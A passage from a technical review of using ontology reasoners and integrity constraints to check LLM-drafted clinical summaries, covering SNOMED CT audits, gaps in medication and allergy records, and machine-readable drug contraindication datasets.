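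Disjointness axioms don't help either, because the record contains nothing about diabetes that the claim could contradict. Language models do add unsupported facts like this. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) reports that one model, Phi3, added 150 of them to 100 discharge summaries.

### Axioms that test the data

Heymans and colleagues illustrate the problem with a data set that contains a single fact, that the individual *i* is a penicillin allergy. A SNOMED CT axiom requires every penicillin allergy to have some penicillin as its causative agent, but the data set does not include one. Under the ordinary semantics, the reasoner infers that *i* has some causative agent *j* that is a penicillin. This inference is medically correct, since something must have caused the allergy, but it means that the axiom can never be used to detect a missing entry.

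The same axiom can serve as an integrity constraint, a condition that the recorded data must explicitly meet. Heymans and colleagues use a semantics for such constraints that Tao, Sirin and others published in 2010. For each individual that it can prove to be a penicillin allergy, the validator looks for a named individual that it can prove to be both the allergy's causative agent and a penicillin. If the data contain only *i*, it reports a violation. Adding causativeAgent(i, j) and Penicillin(j) removes the violation.

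The validator still uses the terminology to draw inferences. If the data describe *j* only as amoxicillin, SNOMED CT's axioms imply that *j* is a penicillin, so the constraint holds. The validator makes the closed-world assumption for the patient's data but keeps the open-world assumption for the definitions, which also have to cover future patients.

Loading a rule about data as an ordinary axiom can hide an invalid entry and add a false statement to the knowledge base. In another of Heymans and colleagues' examples, a rule requires a coded value to be either a *finding with explicit context* or an *event*. The value is a penicillin allergy, which SNOMED CT places under *clinical finding* but under neither of the permitted classes. Checking the rule as a constraint produces a violation, but if the rule is loaded as an axiom, the reasoner infers that the allergy must belong to one of the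 two classes.

### Validating clinical documents in 2011

Heymans and colleagues built their system to enforce a guide from HL7, an organization that sets standards for exchanging health data. The guide explains how to use SNOMED CT codes in HL7's clinical documents, but it was written for people, so designers had to check documents by hand. Heymans and colleagues turned part of the guide into eight integrity constraints.

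HL7's documents are XML files, and a fixed transformation converts each coded statement in them into OWL individuals. For an allergy to penicillin, it creates one individual for the observation and links it to four others: a class code, a mood code (which shows whether the observation has occurred), a code for the kind of observation, and a value. The value belongs to the class of allergies caused by some penicillin. The software then combines these individuals with the OWL version of SNOMED CT, an ontology of the document format, and the constraints. Pellet-ICV, a prototype validator based on the Pellet reasoner, checks the result. In this example, it can infer that the allergy is a clinical finding, as the guide requires.

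Heymans and colleagues tried the method on 26 sample documents from a public archive, 14 of which used SNOMED CT. Of 239 statements about observations, 175 (73%) broke a constraint. Both statements about giving a substance also broke one, as did two of the four about organizers, which group other entries. None of the 13 statements about entities and procedures broke a constraint. The team warns that the sample is too small to be significant.

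In a typical violation, an entry for migraine had *Condition* in the field for the kind of observation and *Migraine* in the field for the value. The guide reserves the first field for things like evaluation procedures, which take a different kind of value from *Migraine*. Replacing *Condition* with the general code *ASSERTION* fixes the entry without changing *Migraine*.

The 73% is therefore a rate of badly placed codes. The patient in the sample may well have had migraines, and an invented migraine entered in the right fields would have passed. The study shows that a reasoner can test whether required data are present and of the right type, but it did not test whether claims were supported.

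The prototype was also a long way from hospital use. It ran on a fragment of 358 SNOMED CT concepts because using the full terminology proved practically impossible. The constraints and document ontology need "or" and "only", so the fast procedure for EL doesn't cover them. The prototype could not yet translate codes composed of several SNOMED CT concepts, such as the code for the penicillin allergy in the sample document. The transformation also dropped the links between statements, including the link between the allergy and the patient's hives. This did no harm in 2011 because HL7's rules apply to single statements, but a checker would need that link to assess a claim that penicillin had caused the hives.

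Some of the guide's rules probably can't become constraints. For example, one requires a priority code wherever there is a need to express urgency, and only a person can judge whether that need exists.

### Consistent, entailed or recorded

Suppose a language model drafts a discharge summary for a patient with a new coronary stent and writes that the patient has a follow-up appointment with cardiology. Let K be the ontology together with the patient's record. A checker can test whether the claim is consistent with K, whether K entails it, and whether it is explicitly recorded. The claim is explicitly recorded if the data contain a named appointment for this patient and K entails that it is a cardiology appointment.

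The table gives the results for four versions of K. The model has invented the appointment in every row except the third.

| What K contains about follow-up | Consistent? | Entailed? | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | no | no |
| an axiom that every stent patient has some cardiology appointment | yes | yes | no |
| a booking at the heart failure clinic, which the ontology places under cardiology | yes | yes | yes |
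| an entry that the patient has no follow-up appointments | no | no | no |

K contains nothing about follow-up, so the entailment test catches the invented appointment without assuming a closed world. The reasoner still treats the appointment as unknown, but the checker is designed to flag any claim the reasoner can't prove. This works only if the reasoner is complete, since an incomplete one might fail to prove a claim that does follow from K.

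The row with the axiom has the same problem as the unnamed penicillin. A hospital may have a policy that every stent patient sees a cardiologist. If the designers write this policy as an ordinary axiom, the reasoner concludes that an appointment exists, the checker accepts the draft's invented appointment, and the patient goes home with nothing booked. The policy should be an integrity constraint instead. The missing booking would then cause a violation, which is useful to know about whatever the draft contains. This mistake is less likely with a more specific claim. If the draft gives the date as March 14, the axiom doesn't entail the claim, because the policy doesn't fix a date.

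Requiring an explicit entry can be too strict, though. If the record lists an artificial hip, the patient must have had an operation, even if no entry describes it. A reasonable policy would be to accept entailment for whatever is true by definition, and to require an entry for anything that someone has to arrange or carry out, such as an appointment, a scan or a prescription. The checker also has to read the entry's status, because a cancelled booking may still be in the data.

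These tests separate a contradiction from a missing fact more clearly than a language model does. The claim in the last row fails the consistency test, while the one in the first row passes it but fails the other two. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact, which relies on a language model's judgment, tended to choose "Not Supported" where clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". Merging the two labels raised its agreement with clinicians on doctors' own summaries by 10 to 15%. The difference matters because a claim that the record doesn't address may be new information that a clinician wants to add.

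### What it costs to close the world

Flagging every claim that lacks an entry in the record treats the record as complete, so true statements are flagged along with invented ones. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows how often this can happen. Two senior medical students compared 100 summaries written by doctors with one section of each patient's hospital notes, which they treated as the only source of truth. They marked 286 passages, 271 as unsupported and 15 as contradicted. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, such passages are usually not errors. The doctor may have known something that was in another part of the record, that nobody had written down, or that changed just before discharge. Using only one section inflates the count, but using the complete notes would remove only the first of these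 causes.

A checker that searches free text may also miss evidence that is in the record. In one configuration, VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on short claims from model-written summaries was 70.9% when it retrieved five facts per claim and 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Restricting the 50-fact search to the current hospital stay lowered agreement to 83.6%. Chung and colleagues also expect many "Not Addressed" verdicts for patients who are new to a hospital that has not imported their old records.

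Coded fields are easier to search, but they have large gaps too. The problem list, for example, is supposed to hold a patient's current diagnoses. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, cite their earlier finding that problem lists in one hospital network were 78.5% complete for breast cancer, 61.9% for diabetes and 4.7% for kidney failure or insufficiency. A checker that treated this list as complete would have flagged nearly every true mention of kidney failure. Among patients whose laboratory results indicated diabetes, the share with diabetes on the list ranged from 60.2% to 99.4% across ten institutions.

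Wright and colleagues' trial tested whether alerts could fill the gaps. Software at four health systems searched other data, such as drugs and laboratory results, for signs of 12 unlisted conditions and suggested adding them. Clinicians added 22.1% of the missing problems when they saw the alerts, against 2.3% without them. The effect is large, but most of the gaps remained. A checker could use the same kind of evidence to find support for a diagnosis that isn't on the list. This support would be weaker than entailment, since Wright and colleagues think some of their alerts were false positives.

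A closed-world checker can also approve false claims, which is more dangerous than raising an unnecessary flag. If a draft states that a patient has no drug allergies and the allergy field is empty, the checker accepts the statement as proved. *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records* reports that only 44.5% of 96,708 patients in one system had any entry in the allergies module. About two thirds of those entries were positive statements that the patient had no known allergies. A closed-world checker would have treated the other 55.5%, some 53,700 patients, as having no allergies too, although nobody had recorded an answer for them. An open-world checker would accept the draft's claim only if someone had entered it in the record.

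Missing details are as common as missing entries. In *Documenting Penicillin Allergy*, Shah, Ridgway and colleagues (2016) studied the records of 232,616 adults, of whom 15.6% had a reported allergy to beta-lactams, the antibiotic family that includes penicillins. Only 39.8% of the patients with a reported allergy had a specific allergen on record. A constraint requiring one, much like Heymans and colleagues' example, would have rejected about three in five of these patients' records. The violations would be genuine, but a clinician reviewing a draft can't do much about them.

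*Exploring spurious penicillin allergy prevalence in general practices in North Wales* found that fewer than half of penicillin allergy records included the nature of the reaction, and attributes this partly to software that didn't require it. But making a field compulsory may not solve the problem, because people can enter "unknown". In *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, which compared primary care and hospital systems, the severity of the reaction was "unknown" in more than 90% of cases. If a constraint allowed this value, those records would pass with the severity still missing, but forbidding it would reject nearly all the records.

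### Closing one field at a time

Designers can close only the fields they expect to be complete and leave the rest open. The current medication list is an obvious candidate for closing, because it is meant to show everything the patient takes. If a draft mentions warfarin and the list doesn't, a flag seems justified.

Some standards already give software a way to tell an empty field from a negative answer. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* describes a standard extract of a patient's record with required sections for allergies, problems and medications. A sender who puts no coded entries in one of these sections has to give a reason, generally that the information is unavailable or that nobody asked. For a known absence, the guide recommends a SNOMED CT code, such as the one for no known allergy. HL7 doesn't discuss reasoners, but a checker could use this distinction.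 An allergy in a draft would conflict with a code for no known allergy, whereas "not asked" would leave the question open.

The guide also shows where closure would be unsafe. Senders omit optional items when they have no data to include. The data may not exist, the sender may not be allowed to share them, or they may not be relevant to the summary, and the recipient can't tell which. Even an explicit negative can be ambiguous. In version 1.1.0 of the guide, HL7 defined the code "no known medications" to mean either that none were known or that the known ones weren't relevant to the record's purpose. The current version has dropped the set of codes that included it.

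An axiom can close a field inside the logic by stating that this patient takes only metformin or lisinopril, but EL can't express that axiom. Even in a logic that can, if the draft adds warfarin, the reasoner will infer that the warfarin is metformin or lisinopril, unless the designers have also declared these drugs disjoint. It is simpler to compute the drug hierarchy with an EL reasoner and then look for a matching entry with an ordinary database query.

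The harder problem is that medication lists are often wrong. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* reports a trial at six clinics in which only 17 of 224 patients had a list that fully matched the history a pharmacist took. The software under test made no difference. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* found that 32% of 327 patients were missing at least one prescription drug from their list. On the same lists, 10% of the prescriptions were no longer current. A checker would accept a claim that the patient takes one of these outdated drugs, because the drug is on the list.

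*Discrepancies in prescribed medications as reported by patients* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the number of false flags. Nurses visited 751 older Dutch patients with long-term prescriptions for several drugs and asked what they were taking. The researchers compared the answers with the lists held by each patient's general practitioner and pharmacy. At least one drug differed for 71.9% of patients, and 21.8% of all drugs differed. About half of the differing drugs, or roughly one in nine of all drugs, were missing from the practitioner's list. The patients took eight drugs on average, so a checker that treated the practitioner's list as complete would wrongly flag about one drug per patient in a draft that named them all correctly. The data are from 2010 to 2012, and patients with fewer prescriptions would presumably have fewer discrepancies.

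Sources disagreed on 14.8% of the drugs that patients took every day, but on 49.8% of creams and other topical drugs. A hospital could therefore treat its list of daily drugs as complete and leave the list open for the rest, although even the lower rate would produce a fair number of false flags.

A hospital's own orders and bookings are probably better candidates for closure, because staff normally have to create an entry to prescribe a drug or book an appointment. Even then, a missing entry only rules out claims about what that field records. If there is no order for warfarin, the checker can reject a claim that the hospital prescribed it during this stay, but not a claim that the patient takes it at home. It can also reject an invented appointment at the hospital's own cardiology clinic, but must treat a claimed appointment with the patient's family doctor as unknown.

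## Audits of clinical terminologies

The proof that flags amoxicillin depends on an axiom stating that every aminopenicillin is a penicillin. Even a reasoner that works correctly would fail to flag amoxicillin if SNOMED CT lacked that axiom, and it would flag azithromycin, the safe alternative, if SNOMED CT mistakenly placed it under *penicillin*.

Lee and colleagues name errors of omission and errors of commission in the quality framework they published in October 2026. An error of omission is a detail missing from the terminology, such as a relationship that should be there, and an error of commission is a detail that shouldn't be there, such as a wrong relationship.

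A consistency check can't find missing axioms. Any situation that satisfies a set of axioms also satisfies any subset of them, so deleting axioms from a consistent ontology always leaves it consistent. The check can find a false axiom only if that axiom contradicts other axioms. SNOMED CT doesn't use disjointness axioms, so the check can't find false axioms there.

### The foot and the pelvis

Mikroyannidi and colleagues (2012) cited an error in which SNOMED CT classified a pelvic injury as a foot injury. Rector, Brandt and Schneider had reported similar anatomical errors in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis* (2011). Their title, and their complaint that SNOMED CT placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, suggest that the error may have been the reverse, with foot injuries classified as pelvic injuries.

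Either version could come from a single wrong link, because of how SNOMED CT represents anatomy. A disease of a part is usually also a disease of the whole. For example, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) is a kind of carditis (inflammation of the heart). *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, by Seyed, Rector and colleagues, explains that the terminology derives this from subclass links alone, using three classes for each body part. *Entire heart* contains whole hearts, *heart part* contains pieces of hearts, and *heart structure* contains both. *Myocardium structure* is a subclass of *heart part*, so anything located in a myocardium structure is also located in a heart structure, and the reasoner places myocarditis under carditis.

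This design needs only the simplest description logic, but it makes the classification of disorders depend on how the anatomy is classified. If someone mistakenly places foot structures under pelvis structures, the reasoner classifies every foot injury as a pelvic injury.

An axiom making foot structures and pelvis structures disjoint would expose the mistake, because the reasoner would report that one of the classes must be empty. But someone has to think of that pair and write the axiom. A rule that different body regions never overlap would be false, since the hip joint belongs to both the pelvis and the leg.

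Rector and colleagues took the concepts in a published list of common diagnoses and read through the classes above each one, checking whether they made sense for two practical projects. In the release they studied, SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and failed to classify a heart attack as ischemic heart disease. They traced each anomaly to its source, changed the suspect axiom and ran the classifier again to see whether the change had the intended effects and no others. Most of the problems were systematic, so correcting one root error usually repaired many concepts.

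Rector and colleagues concluded that their projects could not rely on the hierarchies as they stood. The study was preliminary, gives no error rate, and describes a release that is now more than 15 years old. Still, it shows how a reasoner can help an auditor. The reasoner can't judge whether a foot injury is a pelvic injury, but it shows a person everything that follows from an axiom. In many cases, the team could identify the root cause of an error only with its help. The whole exercise took less than three person-months.

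### Searching for missing links

Reading through a terminology of this size takes too long, so most auditors use a program to flag parts that may contain errors and have experts judge a sample of them.

Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, looked for subtype links that the reasoner had failed to infer. These links are often missing because a concept is primitive, meaning that its definition gives necessary but not sufficient conditions, so the reasoner can't infer that other concepts belong under it.

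Their program starts from a pattern in the hierarchy. If two classes overlap, there is normally one most general class beneath both. In the March 2020 US edition, *neoplasm of peripheral nerves of trunk* and *neoplasm of abdomen* had three:

- neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen
- malignant neoplasm of peripheral nerve of abdomen
- benign ganglioneuroma of abdomen

The other two concepts belong under *neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen*, but that concept was primitive, so the reasoner left all three at the same level. A year later, the concept had a full definition in SNOMED CT, and the links appeared.

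The program found 234,963 such places in the September 2021 US edition. Within them it searched for pairs of unlinked concepts in which one had a more specific definition, and the names of that concept and its ancestors contained every word in the names of the other concept and its ancestors. This left 982 candidate links, 824 of them among clinical findings and procedures. Two experts separately judged a random 150 of the 824, and Abeysinghe and colleagues counted a link as missing only if both experts agreed that it was. By that standard, 118 of the 150 (78.7%) were missing.

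That percentage means that about four in five of the links the program proposes in these two branches are correct. It doesn't measure the share of SNOMED CT's links that are missing, which can't be calculated from the study. If the same rate holds for all 824 candidates, about 650 of them are missing links, which is few compared with the 511,767 subtype links in the January 2018 international edition. But 650 is closer to a minimum than a total, because the program finds only omissions that leave this particular trace. Abeysinghe and colleagues note that nobody has a complete list of missing links to measure such programs against.

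*Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier audit by the same researchers, in which a program proposed 3,228 missing links by substituting words in concept names. A physician reviewed a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89, which suggests that nearly 2,900 of the proposed links are really missing.

#### Eye and vision findings

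A concept can also lack attribute relationships, which a reasoner needs to match the concept against definitions and rules. *Normal intraocular pressure*, for example, once had no relationships indicating that it interprets a pressure measurement or that the result is normal. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*, for which they audited the 5,812 eye and vision findings in the January 2018 edition.

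The team grouped the concepts by the types of attribute relationship in their definitions. The "top area" held the 1,301 concepts whose only type was finding site, which gives the affected part of the body. A few very general concepts may need no other type, but 1,301 seemed too many. The team drew 96 concepts at random from the top area and 96 from the rest. A reviewer trained in medicine and ontologies looked for missing relationships, and an ophthalmologist then checked the reviewer's report and added more.

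The reviewers found relationships missing from 42 of the top-area concepts (43.75%) and 24 of the others (25%). Because the team sampled concepts at random within each group, these percentages estimate how common the defect is, unlike the 78.7%. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 29% for all eye and vision findings. This estimate shouldn't be applied to the rest of SNOMED CT, because Zheng and colleagues chose this branch for its unusually large top area.

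The error rate also depends on what the reviewers considered missing, which partly reflects editorial policy and may change. The same team audited part of the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, and their reviewer reported that 232 of 513 top-area concepts were missing relationships. The head of the thesaurus team confirmed only 99 of these, and accepted 4 of the 113 proposals to add *part of process*, the relationship behind most of the disagreement. By June 2020, however, that relationship had been added to 129 of the concepts.

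#### An older study of naming patterns

In 2012 Mikroyannidi and colleagues tried a method that needed no medical knowledge. Their program grouped concepts whose axioms had a similar form, so that exceptions to a pattern would stand out. For example, if a concept has "chronic" in its name, its definition should presumably refer to the value *Chronic*. In the July 2010 release, only 76 of 1,503 axioms involving "chronic" concepts, about 5%, referred to *Chronic* explicitly.

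The 5% figure makes SNOMED CT look worse than it was, because a concept can also inherit the value from a broader class. When queries included the reasoner's inferences, 131 of 420 "chronic" concepts and 147 of 509 "acute" ones still lacked the expected value, and these were only candidates for expert review. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but a checker's rule for chronic conditions would still miss any concept that has "chronic" in its name but no corresponding value, stated or inherited.

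### Comparing audits

Audits of SNOMED CT count different things and often use different words for the same thing, so their results can't readily be combined into one error rate. Lee and colleagues collected 251 usable terms for errors from 70 studies. Their framework sorts errors by the component affected (a concept, a description, a subtype relationship or an attribute relationship) and by eight quality factors, such as correctness, consistency and completeness.

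One of the researchers, an expert with over 10 years of experience, used the method to audit 58 concepts for CT scans that Canada had added to its national edition, and found at least one potential issue in 38. The most common, in 28 concepts, was a wrong definition status. In several cases the relationships fully described the concept, but it was marked as primitive, which stops a reasoner from inferring subtypes. The audit found no false relationships. In one concept for a scan with contrast, three of the four groups of relationships omitted the contrast medium.

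The figure of 38 out of 58 comes from one person's assessment of one small set of local additions. Classifying the issues also took some discussion. When the three researchers independently sorted ten of them, they initially agreed on six. They had placed the issue of wrong definition statuses under three different quality factors.

### What the defects do to queries

The harm a defect does depends on how many patients have the affected codes. Hao and colleagues measured this using the records of about 7 million Americans who had been tested for COVID-19 or diagnosed with it or another acute respiratory illness. The data included about 567 million diagnosis entries, many of which the team had to translate from billing codes into SNOMED CT.

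Researchers gathered 407 missing and 48 wrong subtype links that experts had confirmed in earlier audits and that were still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition of SNOMED CT. For each error, they searched for patients with the broader diagnosis or any of its subtypes, once with the error in place and once with it corrected. Recall is the share of patients with the diagnosis whom the search finds, and precision is the share of patients found who have the diagnosis.

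In one of the worst cases, a search for *arthritis of knee* found only 47,552 of the 660,907 patients it should have found, a recall of 7%, because *osteoarthritis of knee* was not among its subtypes. Wrong links similarly reduced precision. A search for *dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery* returned 345 patients, but only 5 remained after the team removed a wrong link from *dissection of cerebral artery*, a tear that need not form an aneurysm.

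Many defects had almost no effect on the search, though. The missing link between *cerebellar ataxic gait* and *cerebellar gait* made it miss 3 of 33,249 patients, and for 16 of the 48 wrong links there were no patients to retrieve. Hao and colleagues report that missing links significantly reduced recall and wrong links significantly reduced precision (p < 0.001 for both). But they tested whether the typical value was below 1, and since neither measure can exceed 1, even tiny losses support that hypothesis. The low p-values therefore don't show that the losses were large. The patient counts are more useful because they show which defects to repair first.

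### What the defects do to a safety checker

A safety axiom for a class works like one of these searches because it should apply to every patient or drug in the class. In the same data, *gastric ulcer without hemorrhage and without perforation* was missing from the corresponding class of peptic ulcers. A rule against giving ibuprofen to patients in that class would have covered 24,122 patients and missed another 76,227.

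Using a broader class can reduce the number of missed concepts, because other links often still place a concept under it. For the ulcer defect, recall was 24% for the class itself but averaged 95% across that class and all the classes above it. However, broader classes also cover more patients who don't need the warning, and they include any concepts wrongly linked to their subtypes.

The same problem affects drugs. Abeysinghe and colleagues also ran their program on the cancer thesaurus, and an expert confirmed 17 of 20 proposed links between drugs and other substances. One linked the cancer drug rituximab to a product that combines it with an enzyme. Without that link, a rule about rituximab would have missed the combined product unless the rule's designers had listed that product separately.

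A missing link doesn't always silence a checker, however. Its effect depends on what the checker is trying to prove:

| What the checker tests | Effect of a missing link | Effect of a wrong link |
|---|---|---|
| whether a plan breaks a safety axiom | misses a danger | flags a safe plan |
| whether a draft denies something in the record | misses a contradiction | reports a false contradiction |
| whether the record entails a claim | flags a supported claim | accepts an unsupported claim |

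Suppose the record lists osteoarthritis of the knee and a draft summary mentions arthritis of the knee. If the link between the two concepts is missing, the reasoner can't prove the claim, so the checker flags a true statement as unsupported. Wrong links are more dangerous when the goal is to catch unsupported claims. Given the wrong link between the cerebral artery concepts, a draft could turn a recorded dissection into an aneurysm, and the checker would accept it as proved. Auditors have confirmed far fewer wrong links than missing ones in published audits, but they have also searched for them less.

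Hao and colleagues counted patients in searches, so their study doesn't show how many flags a working checker would miss. That number would depend on the hospital's rules, its patients and the codes its clinicians prefer.

### Withdrawals and corrections

SNOMED CT's editors do find and correct many errors. When they withdraw a concept, they usually record a reason. Lee and colleagues counted the reasons in the December 2025 edition:

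| Recorded reason | Withdrawn concepts |
|---|---|
| duplicate of another concept | 38,888 |
| ambiguous | 32,800 |
| moved elsewhere | 22,433 |
| does not follow editorial policy | 15,807 |
| limited | 12,869 |
| outdated | 9,041 |
| derived from a classification | 9,011 |
| technical error | 2,545 |
| meaning unknown | 415 |

These add up to about 143,800 concepts, half of them duplicates or ambiguous. The total isn't an error rate, because a concept that has moved elsewhere may have had nothing wrong with it, and the concepts now in use may have undiscovered defects. The table also leaves out the errors that matter most to a reasoner, which are wrong or missing relationships. SNOMED CT gives no reasons for withdrawing relationships, and a relationship that was never added can't be withdrawn.

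The audits give some evidence of how quickly errors are corrected. Hao and colleagues began with 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in editions from 2015 to 2022, and SNOMED CT had added 368 of them (45%) by September 2023. Within 18 months, 19 of 67 wrong links confirmed in the March 2022 edition had been removed. Zheng and colleagues did not report their eye and vision findings to SNOMED International, but two years later its editors had corrected 23 of the 42 faulty top-area concepts. The editors had apparently reached the same conclusion independently, which is good evidence that the reviewers were right about those 23.

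Corrections can now reach users sooner because new editions come out every month. The release notes for SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2022 International Edition* (2022) list faster content changes and more automated validation as benefits of the monthly schedule. The new schedule also removed the alpha and beta stages that used to precede a release. SNOMED International's planning page *Frequency of Releases* assumed that quality assurance would "be reduced, but more automated" and that the next release would fix any problems.

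Automated tests catch some errors more easily than others. According to Lee and colleagues, SNOMED International's release tests include over 200 database scripts, which mainly check that the files conform to the specification. SNOMED International's *Pre-release validation* lists tests of this sort, such as checks that identifiers are unique and that descriptions refer to existing concepts. Other tests compare the content with editorial principles and the terminology's logical design. A well-formed link from a foot structure to a pelvis structure could pass all of these tests unless someone had written one for that mistake.

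Rector and colleagues recommended keeping a permanent set of tests that covers every error found so far and running it before each release. A hospital could keep its own, smaller set for its checker. One test would check that *amoxicillin* is under *penicillin*, and another that *azithromycin* is not. *Do I have to consume SNOMED CT on a monthly basis?* describes a SNOMED International service that lists the changes between any two release dates. The hospital could use it to see which of its rules a new edition might affect.

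Withdrawals cause a further problem because old patient records keep the old codes. If a clinician recorded an allergy years ago using a concept that SNOMED CT has withdrawn, a reasoner working from the current hierarchy may be unable to place it, and the warning won't fire. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that some withdrawn concepts have no current equivalent. For its own searches, the study used a table that links withdrawn concepts to current ones and grades each link from 0 to 3. The table came from NHS Digital, part of England's health service. At grade 0, the old concept always belongs under the new one, so a checker could safely follow the link. At grade 3, the old concept had at least two meanings, and a clinician would have to find out which one applied to the patient.

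## Audits of contraindication and drug-interaction knowledge

Even an error-free edition of SNOMED CT would contain no safety axioms, so a checker's designers usually take the medical content for such axioms from official product information or a drug-interaction database. Researchers have measured how much of this material a computer can use and how much the sources agree.

### Coding the contraindications of 688 drugs

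Schechner, Andrikyan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications*, reviewed the German product information for the 688 drugs most often prescribed in Germany. They read the section on contraindications, and also the sections on warnings, interactions and pregnancy, where contraindications sometimes appear. One researcher extracted the contraindications and another verified them. They identified 4,676 pairs of a drug and a situation that rules it out, with a median of five per drug.

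The team then tried to express each situation in codes that German hospitals already record. They succeeded with 2,129 of the 4,676, or 45.5%.

| What rules the drug out | Example | Extracted | Coded | Share coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clinical condition | ibuprofen during active bleeding | 4,072 | 1,652 | 40.6% |
| reduced kidney function | metformin with an eGFR below 30 | 108 | 83 | 76.9% |
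| a group of drugs | simvastatin with inhibitors of the enzyme CYP3A4 | 181 | 140 | 77.3% |
| one other drug | ciclosporin with dabigatran | 315 | 254 | 80.6% |

Clinical conditions account for 87% of the contraindications and are by far the hardest to code. Schechner and colleagues note that prescribing software has mostly focused on drug interactions and kidney function, the easier categories in this table. A short list of common dangers would also miss most contraindications, since the ten most frequent situations, led by severe liver insufficiency (74 drugs) and pregnancy (66), make up only 19.1% of those coded.

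Most of the coded conditions (1,544 of 1,652) have a diagnosis code from the German version of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Many also have a code for a laboratory test, and a few have one for an operation. For 147 conditions, the team used a drug as evidence of the disease. For example, doctors prescribe roflumilast only for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so a patient who takes it must have the disease even if nobody coded the diagnosis.

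#### Why "clinically relevant" has no code

The team accepted a diagnosis code only if it covered the condition and nothing else. If the product information named a group with examples, such as arrhythmias including AV block, they coded only the examples. They left out contraindications that depend on the dose, a time limit or how the patient receives the drug. They also left out any condition with a vague modifier such as "clinically relevant".

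When a drug is contraindicated in "clinically relevant hypertension", a diagnosis code can show that a patient has hypertension, but not whether a doctor would consider it relevant to that drug. Coding the phrase as plain hypertension would flag many patients who could safely take the drug, and choosing a blood pressure cut-off would require experts to agree on one. Schechner and colleagues preferred to miss some contraindications, because clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts start to override them.

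Vague terms can be interpreted precisely if an accepted definition exists. For example, the product information often mentions "moderate" or "severe" kidney insufficiency, which the team interpreted as an eGFR below 60 and below 30, respectively, following an international guideline.

*Inconsistencies and Ambiguities in Liver-Disease-Related Contraindications* (Weisbach, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) points out that cirrhosis is the only liver disease with an agreed severity score. Yet "severe liver insufficiency" is the most frequent item in the German dataset. Three of the dataset's creators had earlier worked on *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* (Then, Andrikyan and colleagues, 2022), which gives "severe hepatic impairment" as an example of a term that ICD-10 can't adequately express. The two phrases mean nearly the same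 thing, so the 45.5% depends partly on what the coders counted as adequate.

#### What a richer language could recover

The other 2,547 contraindications (54.5%) dropped out, 820 of them because they concerned hypersensitivity to the drug itself. Another 635 depended on additional conditions, and 382 had no suitable code. The remaining 710 fell into smaller categories.

Schechner and colleagues matched lists of codes and did not use a description logic. Nobody seems to have tested how many of the 2,547 such a logic could express, so what follows is inferred from the reasons for exclusion.

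The 820 hypersensitivities look the most promising because, as with amoxicillin, designers could write a version of the penicillin axiom for each drug. If that worked for all 820, the share of usable contraindications would rise from 45.5% to 63%. The axioms would still work only for patients whose records include the allergen, and many allergy records omit it.

The coding systems also seem to be part of the problem, judging by the figures from Then and colleagues. They extracted 3,999 contraindication statements from the German, British and US product information for the same 158 drugs. They called a statement clear if practically all prescribers would agree on whether it applied to a given patient, and codable if ordinary software could recognize it from codes or a hand-written algorithm. They rated 26.8% of the statements unclear and 62.5% not codable. Even if every unclear statement was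 also uncodable, more than 1,400 clear statements could not be coded.

| Subject of the statement | Unclear to prescribers | Not codable |
|---|---|---|
| immune system | 4.9% | 92.7% |
| liver | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| all statements | 26.8% | 62.5% |

Then and colleagues mainly blame the vague wording of the product information. This explanation fits the liver statements well, but not the immune system statements, which are presumably mostly about hypersensitivities and which doctors find easy to understand.

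Some of the 635 contraindications with additional conditions should be recoverable too. For example, one statement in Then and colleagues' sample rules out a drug for women over 35 with migraine. Once ordinary software has calculated the patient's age, EL can join the three facts with ⊓. Doses and time limits also need to be processed outside the logic first. SNOMED CT is more detailed than ICD-10, so it would probably have a concept for some of the 382 contraindications without a suitable code.

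A formal language cannot make a vague phrase precise. A designer could create a class called *ClinicallyRelevantHypertension* and write a valid axiom about it, but nothing in a patient's record would place the patient in that class, so the axiom would never produce a flag. A harder example is the product information for the anticoagulant apixaban, which rules the drug out for any condition "if considered a significant risk factor for major bleeding" and so leaves the decision to the prescriber. Then and colleagues suspect that manufacturers may choose such wording to pass legal responsibility to the doctor.

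### Two automated approaches

Schechner and colleagues did their coding by hand and expect the lists to need continuous maintenance as product information changes. Other teams have automated most of the work.

*Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)* (DeLuca, Matentzoglu et al., 2025) describes a database for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of approved drugs. Its main drug list has 2,836 drugs approved in the United States, Europe or Japan, and a longer version adds drugs approved in India and Russia. Its disease list has 22,779 entries based on Mondo, an ontology of diseases. For the contraindications, a language model listed the diseases mentioned in US drug labels, and other software linked each name to an ontology identifier. This produced 3,982 contraindications for 994 drugs. A manual check found 96 of 100 passages fully satisfactory, but those passages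 covered what the drugs treat, not their contraindications.

MeDIC stores each contraindication as a pair of one drug and one disease, which can lose a qualification. If a label rules out a drug for patients who have a disease and a further complication, the language model may record only the drug and the disease. DeLuca and colleagues report that the drug can then be listed both as a treatment for the disease and as contraindicated in it. MeDIC can attach context such as an age group to a pair, and an axiom could keep the complication as a second condition, but only if the extraction step had captured it.

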